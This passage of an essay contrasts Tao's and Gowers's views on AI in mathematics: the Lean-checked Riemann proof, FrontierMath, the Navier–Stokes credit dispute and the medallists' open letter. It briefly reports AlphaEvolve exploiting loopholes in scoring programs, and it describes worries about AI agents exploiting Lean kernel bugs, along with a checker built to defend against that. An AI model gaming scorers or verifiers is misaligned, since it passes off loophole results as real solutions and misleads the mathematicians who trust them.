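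The project is good evidence that machine-checked proof and large teams can work, but its problem was unusually well suited to them. Tao chose it partly because it suited a large group. It needed little advanced mathematics, anyone could measure its progress, and a method that failed on hard questions might still work on easy ones. Many research problems have none of these advantages. If a theorem depends on one new idea, a team cannot divide up the work until somebody has it.

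### Tao's forecasts

In a 2023 essay for Microsoft, Tao predicted that the AI of 2026, used properly, would be a "trustworthy co-author" in mathematical research. He was more cautious in 2024, when he told Scientific American that AI would be a great co-pilot within three years. A mathematician who believed a step was true but couldn't prove it could hand it to the AI. Tony Wu and Christian Szegedy, co-founders of the AI company xAI, had told the interviewer that in two to three years machines would be better than any human at finding proofs. Tao thought this "maybe a little bit aggressive". He could imagine 20 people and many AIs proving a big theorem piece by piece, but expected that to be many years away.

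That September, after trying OpenAI's o1 model, Tao compared it to a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student. He was more excited by what he called industrial-scale mathematics. Mathematicians prove theorems one at a time, like craftsmen painting wooden dolls, and he wanted them to direct AI systems that could work on hundreds or thousands at once.

In a November 2025 paper, Tao and three co-authors tested AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. In AlphaEvolve, an LLM writes short programs that construct mathematical objects, a scoring program measures how good each object is, and the LLM modifies the best programs. Across 67 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in most cases and beat it in several. It was also very good at finding loopholes in the scoring. If the scoring program accepted answers that were too approximate, AlphaEvolve could get a high score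 without solving the intended problem.

He also followed AI's progress on Paul Erdős's problems, more than 1,000 of which are on a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. In January 2026 he called AI's solution to problem 728, on when one product of factorials divides another, a milestone because the AI had found it more or less autonomously after some feedback on a first attempt. He warned that people publicise successes and rarely report failures, which makes the tools look better than they are. In March he still considered the models assistants, not peers.

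AI then began to replace the volunteers in Tao's own projects. In January 2026, while setting up tasks for the prime number theorem project, he asked whether people still replied "claim" to take one, as in the Equational Theories Project (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026). On 21 June he posted about another project, which puts numerical estimates about primes and related topics into Lean. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026) reports that AI was completing almost every task he issued within hours. Only weeks earlier, the tasks had taken weeks for volunteers who knew both Lean and number theory.

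### Checking the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that a smooth formula gives the number of primes up to *x* with an error never much larger than √*x*. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the formula is off by about 38,000, well below √*x*, which is a million. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters had still been predicting a proof in 2035 a week earlier.

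No team of referees could have read the proof that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November, which had 17 million lines of Lean and no accompanying paper. Williams (2026) wrote in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this was probably more Lean than people had ever written. Jay (2026) reported in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of the more than 175,000 files contained any comments.

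The Lean community certified it the next day. Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, had listed four questions to ask about any AI-written proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them in turn.

1. Is the formal statement the right one? It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
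2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people had compiled it without errors.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found that they matched.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's own kernel, the small program that has the final word on every step, accepted it. So did several other checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages.

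Tao's earlier Equational Theories Project had used some of the same safeguards. Programs called leanchecker and lean4lean automatically rechecked contributions from strangers. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran both on the Riemann proof, as he records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Another checker, con-leche, was new and was written by Joachim Breitner, who had also worked on the Equational Theories Project. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner explains that AI models became very good that year at finding bugs in Lean's kernel. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem, though he has not seen one do so unasked. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory.

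On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been reading the draft for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. The much longer proof was easier to trust because it was in Lean. In 2014 Tao had predicted that computers would replace human referees, as they did for the Lean proof.

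However, a Lean check does not show that an accompanying paper is correct. Torres also describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. An AI system that translates a paper into Lean may find a different argument. Readers could then wrongly believe that Lean had checked the paper, which may still contain mistakes.

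### Who did the work

Alpöge chose the direction, by analogy with an argument that works in a simpler setting, and spent months on it with Claude. His role resembles the one Tao had described for the mathematician, but Claude did much more than fill in a missing step, developing large parts of the argument in areas where Alpöge was not an expert. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Tao's 2023 word "co-author" fits this better than his 2024 word "co-pilot".

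It is hard to say how much Alpöge's direction mattered. In August, Anthropic had reported that an earlier Claude could not prove the Riemann hypothesis when asked, although it improved a related result. This might mean that Claude needed a guide, but Alpöge also had a newer model. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, which is evidence against the need for a guide. Even if an expert was necessary for the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, one may not be necessary for the next problem of similar difficulty.

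After the proof was complete, a large team of volunteers set out to shorten it, and within days they had cut it by about a fifth, to 13.7 million lines. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and a few colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released two rewritten versions. The readable one had 478,000 lines, including documentation, and the compact one had about 76,000 lines of code. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, while the compact version takes one or two hours on an ordinary computer that already has Mathlib, according to Jay.

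The volunteers moved on to the readable version. By the morning of 27 November they had merged more than 2,000 further changes, but it was still about 480,000 lines long. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, thought the effort was stuck and needed a bigger step than he could attempt against the resources others had. Lean let the volunteers work together without trusting one another, as Tao had said it would. But a few people with a strong model and plenty of computing power achieved far more than the crowd. This is a serious problem for the third part of Tao's approach, because the small, well-defined tasks that suit a crowd of strangers also suit AI.

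### A proof that nobody yet understands

Tao commented on the proof the day it appeared. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new results from Alpöge and his collaborators by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow, which had a readable paper. Next was a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which had a clear strategy but a paper that needed more work. The Riemann proof came last. From a very early look, it seemed to use the full power of the Langlands program, which connects number theory to other fields. Tao expected the proof to take some time to digest, but noted that at least there was a human author to ask.

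Alpöge released the proof before he had mastered all the mathematics in it, so having an author helps less than usual. McBurnett reports that Buzzard said "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Still, much of the proof formalizes known mathematics. The final argument takes up only 6.6% of the original code. The rest builds the tools it needs, and Jay reports that many of these are established theories that nobody had yet added to Mathlib. Jay roughly estimates that the compact version would fill fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, which is long, but specialists could work through it.

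Tao had expected this kind of work. In 2024 he predicted a new type of mathematician who would make AI-generated proofs comprehensible, partly by experiment. If a proof uses ten hypotheses, for example, you can delete one and see whether the proof still works. This is easy to try in Lean and takes no insight to start. In his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao argued that mathematicians should care less about who proves something first and more about giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". The Riemann hypothesis does not have its right proof yet. Dehaye, who worked on the zeta function about fifteen years ago, found Anthropic's readable version much shorter than the original but still not elegant.

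## Where they agree and where they part

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that passed the Lean check Tao's large collaborations rely on could still fail Gowers's test for a motivated proof. But the two men are closer than this difference suggests, since both think such a proof would leave most of the work undone. They have discussed the implications mainly in writing, and some of Gowers's contributions have appeared on Tao's blog.

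### The committee and the interviews

In February 2024 both men joined the advisory committee of the AIMO Prize, a competition for AI systems that solve olympiad problems. According to XTX Markets' *AIMO Prize Appoints Advisory Committee Members* (2024), their job was to advise on technical matters and help design the contests. Later that year the research group Epoch AI interviewed them about the future of mathematics, along with Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, and Evan Chen, an expert on the olympiad. Gowers and Tao both expected the subject to become more experimental. Tao wanted to test a million statements and look for patterns in which of them were true. Gowers compared the computer to a test tube where you shake a problem and see what comes out.

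Epoch AI was also building FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems for testing AI, each with a single exact number as its answer. *Calabi-Yau at 50*, a paper by one of the problem-setters, reports that AI solved about 2% of them at the launch in late 2024, and that people felt the benchmark would stay hard for AI for years. Within months the scores were between 10% and 25%, so Epoch AI added Tier 4, with problems that a professional might give to a collaborator or an advanced postdoc.

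Scores on Tier 4 also rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, and its successor Claude Fable 5 then reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98%. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that by 12 September AI had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once.

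AI systems have had less success with open problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of Erdős's problems that were still open in August 2026 and gave each AI system $300 per problem to prove or disprove them in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%.

### Common ground

Gowers thinks that rigorous proof will matter even more as AI produces more mathematics. He wrote in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* that without it, the doubts that already surround some areas of human mathematics would become far worse. Tao had built his projects on the same belief. In 2024 he told Epoch AI that in around five years he might explain a proof to an assistant that would help formalize it. Gowers did something close to this in 2026, when he used an AI system called Aristotle to formalize a complicated paper in Lean without needing to know any Lean.

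They also agree that published proofs hide too much. This was Gowers's main argument for a database. Tao told Epoch AI that the AI of 2024 was very bad at working out what to learn from a failed approach, which Epoch AI blamed partly on the lack of failed attempts in the training data. By July 2026 Tao was also worried about human readers. Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) describes a lecture in which he said that mathematicians used to let outcomes speak for themselves, which worked until AI could produce outcomes without a visible process. He advised mathematicians to tell readers what they had tried and what had gone wrong.

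Gowers worries most about the possible destruction of mathematical culture. He imagines a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. The libraries would survive, but nobody would know how to use them, and reviving the subject would take decades. AI could have a similar effect more slowly, if people stopped putting in the years it takes to become an expert. The literature would keep growing, but nearly all of it would be like the old papers that nobody reads today.

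Tao reaches a similar worry by asking how mathematics becomes useful. Engineers and physicists take it from textbooks, not the latest journals, so the most valuable applications come only when a result reaches canonicalization, the last of his five stages. He adds that AI depends on centuries of this work. On his account, a company that cared only about better AI would still have some reason to want mathematicians around, at least until AI could write the textbooks.

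### How long will people be needed?

All four of Epoch AI's interviewees thought that AI could in principle do mathematical research without people. Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people in about ten years. Gowers foresaw that AI could eventually do everything a mathematician does, which would take people "out of the loop". Tao thought unassisted research very unlikely within three to four years, because people would first need a lot of experience working with AI. He allowed that something like a Manhattan Project might manage it within a decade.

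For finding proofs, at least, Tao was too cautious, as OpenAI's single-prompt results showed about two years later.

Tao based his forecasts on the idea that people and machines are good at different things. Wong (2024), who interviewed him that autumn, paraphrased him as saying that their strengths were complementary. According to a summary of the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao* (2026), he said in March 2026 that AI's strength was breadth and people's was depth. AI tools succeeded on only 1% or 2% of individual problems but could attempt a huge number, while people could go deeper into one.

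The Riemann hypothesis is about as deep as problems get, so the November proof counts heavily against this version of the idea. Astra's 3% on the Erdős problems shows that AI still fails on most hard open problems, but it doesn't support the idea, because it doesn't show that people would succeed on them. Mathematicians had not solved any of those 68 problems either, some of them after decades, and few people could settle two of them for $300 each.

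Gowers asks why AI couldn't also do whatever jobs a division of labour leaves to people. He applies this question even to his own suggestions, such as that future mathematicians might choose the best parts of a vast amount of AI-generated mathematics and write books about them. He then imagined ChatGPT 8.2 talking to you briefly about your tastes and writing the ideal textbook for you alone. He expects people to stay better at this kind of work for only "a little while yet". He thinks AI will eventually be better at posing problems and building theories too. He says this could happen within two to three years, though he hopes we might get lucky and have quite a bit longer.

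Tao gave a partial answer in a 2026 lecture by treating the human role as a choice. He asked his audience to assume that AI would soon do a reasonable fraction of mathematical tasks, and to decide where they wanted to use it. Klowden and Tao (2026) had already argued in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that AI should stay human-centred. Chess players kept playing after computers overtook them, and De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask in *After Math*, a guest post on Tao's blog, whether mathematicians should do the same. The comparison is limited because people pay to watch chess, whereas universities and governments may not pay for research that a machine does better.

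Explaining proofs would be a good test of the disagreement, since both men see it as important work for people. Gowers's 2013 blind test could be repeated with harder material. Specialists would read explanations of the same AI-generated proof, some written by an expert and others by an LLM, and then try to use the proof's ideas on a related problem. If the LLM's readers did as well as the expert's, the complementary roles Tao describes for people and AI would have to rest on choice alone.

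### What is mathematics for?

Gowers and Tao differed most publicly after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. The prize problem asks whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that speeds become infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

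Five days earlier, while the problem was still open, Tao (2026) had explained why a solution might do harm. He thought knowing the answer would hardly change weather forecasting, because engineers already know from experience what their simulations can and cannot do. The problem was valuable for the ideas people would develop while working on it, and a mainly AI-generated solution might "contaminate" it as a source of further advances. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved blowup without any outside force, but they also relied heavily on AI, so their result does little to ease Tao's worry about what people learn.

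On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published an open letter, which Tao introduced on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, and that other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying the ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. If companies produce answers ever faster, solving problems can work against that understanding, because students lose the problems they would have learned from and nobody has time to absorb the ideas.

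The medallists thought AI could speed up genuine study and did not reject it. They made no specific demands, saying only that mathematicians, companies and society must deal with the problem urgently. Tao regretted that there had been no time for wider consultation. By 16 September the letter had more than 7,200 signatures.

Tao's tone toward AI companies changed. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, notes that he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months before he called it "that infamous advertisement" and complained that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous AI whether or not society benefited. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, announced that 42 mathematicians had written to the society's president about the danger AI poses to humanity. Tao supported them,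 but his work with the AI industry made him ineligible to sign.

Gowers explained on 17 September why he had not signed the medallists' letter, in a post that Tao also published. He began with a story that supports it. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that two whole-number cubes never add up to a third, and likewise for every higher power. He looked at the gaps between consecutive cubes, hoping to see why none of them was a cube, and then at the gaps between the gaps:

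- cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- gaps: 7, 19, 37, 61
- gaps between those: 12, 18, 24
- and again: 6, 6

He found by experiment that taking repeated differences of *n*th powers always leads to a constant row of *n*!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. This didn't help him with Fermat, but he understood difference sequences much better when he later studied them. If an AI system had told him the answer, he might not have made the attempt.

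Gowers disagreed with the signatories over the word "proxy". He held, as he had in an essay 25 years earlier, that mathematicians range from those who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding as a very important means to that, to those who mainly want understanding and value problems as a means to it. He thought it good that mathematics had both, and did not want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. But he agreed that there was a crisis, refused to be "a member of some opposing camp" and worried that the community might become bitterly divided. He also disclosed that OpenAI had given him free and early access to models but had never paid him.

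No experiment can show which end of the spectrum is right, but where mathematicians sit on it affects what AI takes away from them. If you mainly want understanding, a machine's proof gives you something to work on. If you enjoy solving the problem yourself, it may leave you with nothing to do. Gowers has twice seen GPT 5.6 Pro solve, in one attempt, a problem that he liked and had thought hard about. He wrote that it felt like having the rug pulled from under his feet, though he was quite pleased to have the answers. Gowers, who defends problem-solvers against the letter, may therefore have more to lose than Tao, who signed it.

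The medallists' factual claim, that a flood of answers will damage understanding, is easier to test. You could count how many human-written papers use new ideas from AI-generated proofs, and check whether students still choose fields where AI has solved the main problems. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, gives a reason to expect practical damage as well. People who lack understanding often cannot work out which question they need to ask, so we cannot give up understanding and still get useful answers.

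Two critics replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argued that mathematicians already build on theorems they don't fully understand, and that their idea of understanding has changed before. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, agreed with the medallists about understanding but pointed out that universities had rewarded the number of papers for decades. I find Doğan's criticism harder to answer because it applies even if the medallists are right.

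### Who deserves credit?

The Navier–Stokes result also started an argument over credit. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) summarises a statement that Buckmaster published a few hours before OpenAI's announcement, about his unpublished work with Alpöge. The two had proved blowup under smooth forces for several related equations, with a lot of help from Claude and from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster credited the basic ideas to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and thought Martínez-Zoroa would deserve a Fields Medal. OpenAI's manuscript listed "OPENAI" as its only author. Live Science reported in September that Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his work, and that OpenAI denies having seen it. Lean cannot settle this dispute because it does not check where an idea came from.

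Three months earlier, mathematicians had tried to set rules for such cases in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which grew out of a September 2025 workshop and which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. The *Leiden Declaration* calls for credit and responsibility to stay with people and never go to automated systems. In a comment quoted in a forum discussion of the declaration, Tao endorsed its statements and recommendations "wholeheartedly". He explained elsewhere that mathematicians had long passed on their values informally, from adviser to student, and now needed to make them explicit.

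Gowers had been at the workshop and was glad that the declaration existed, but he did not sign it because it expressed more confidence than he had. When OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem, he did not think the people who explained the proof, though they did so beautifully, should get credit for the solution. In the long run he expects the link between theorems and their owners to break down, much as most stars are not named after an astronomer, or named at all, and nobody minds. For now, he strongly favours crediting people whose ideas AI may have used.

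Gowers would also change what earns credit. If Person A gets an LLM to solve an important problem with one prompt, and Person B works out what the proof means and explains it to other mathematicians, he would give Person B "the lion's share" of the credit. This credit would be more like the gratitude readers feel towards the author of a beautiful textbook than admiration for talent and speed.

Tao's position is close to this in one respect, since he wants mathematicians to care less about who proves a theorem first, though he has not proposed a split between Person A and Person B. The two differ more clearly on institutions. The declaration calls for results to keep going through peer-reviewed journals and books, and Tao endorsed its recommendations as a whole. Gowers rejects this recommendation about publishing, and would welcome the collapse of the present journal system if AI-generated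 papers overwhelmed it, provided that a better way of organising the literature replaced it. Hiring committees will do more than declarations to settle the matter. An early test will be whether the people who eventually make the proof of the Riemann hypothesis understandable get jobs and prizes for doing so.

### Motivated explanations

Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, asks universities to give new "motivated explanations" the kind of credit they have given to proofs of open problems. His proposal, in *If math is more than proof*, a guest post on Tao's blog, would reward Person B. A motivated explanation answers the question "how would you think of that?" It introduces a definition only after the reader has seen the problem it solves. It may start with an idea that is slightly wrong, and it should show why the theorem was worth stating.

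This is close to Gowers's idea of a motivated proof, but his format is stricter and allows only standard moves. In the proof that *x*² is continuous at 3, Gowers would leave δ open until the end, whereas Sanderson could start with a wrong guess. Near 3, the factor |*x* + 3| is about 6, so he might try δ = ε/6. With ε = 1, *x* can then be arbitrarily close to 3⅙, whose square is 10 1/36, so the error can be slightly more than 1. The guess fails because |*x* + 3| can be a little above 6. Fixing it gives the same δ as Gowers's version, but the reader also sees a failure and how to learn from it.

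Gowers and Sanderson also want different readers. Gowers designed his database partly to train AI, so he needed entries in a uniform format. Sanderson is writing for people and accepts that judging an explanation is partly subjective: "There will never be Lean for motivated explanations." Gowers's interface is an attempt at a partial equivalent, but his plan to pay moderators as well suggests that Sanderson is right that the rest needs human judgment.

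Sanderson's best example of motivated explanation is *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a book Gowers edited in which experts introduce their fields. Editing it took roughly half of Gowers's working time for about five years. Gowers has said that he probably wouldn't have been offered the job without a Fields Medal, and Sanderson thinks it's a shame that anyone should need one to feel justified in doing such work.
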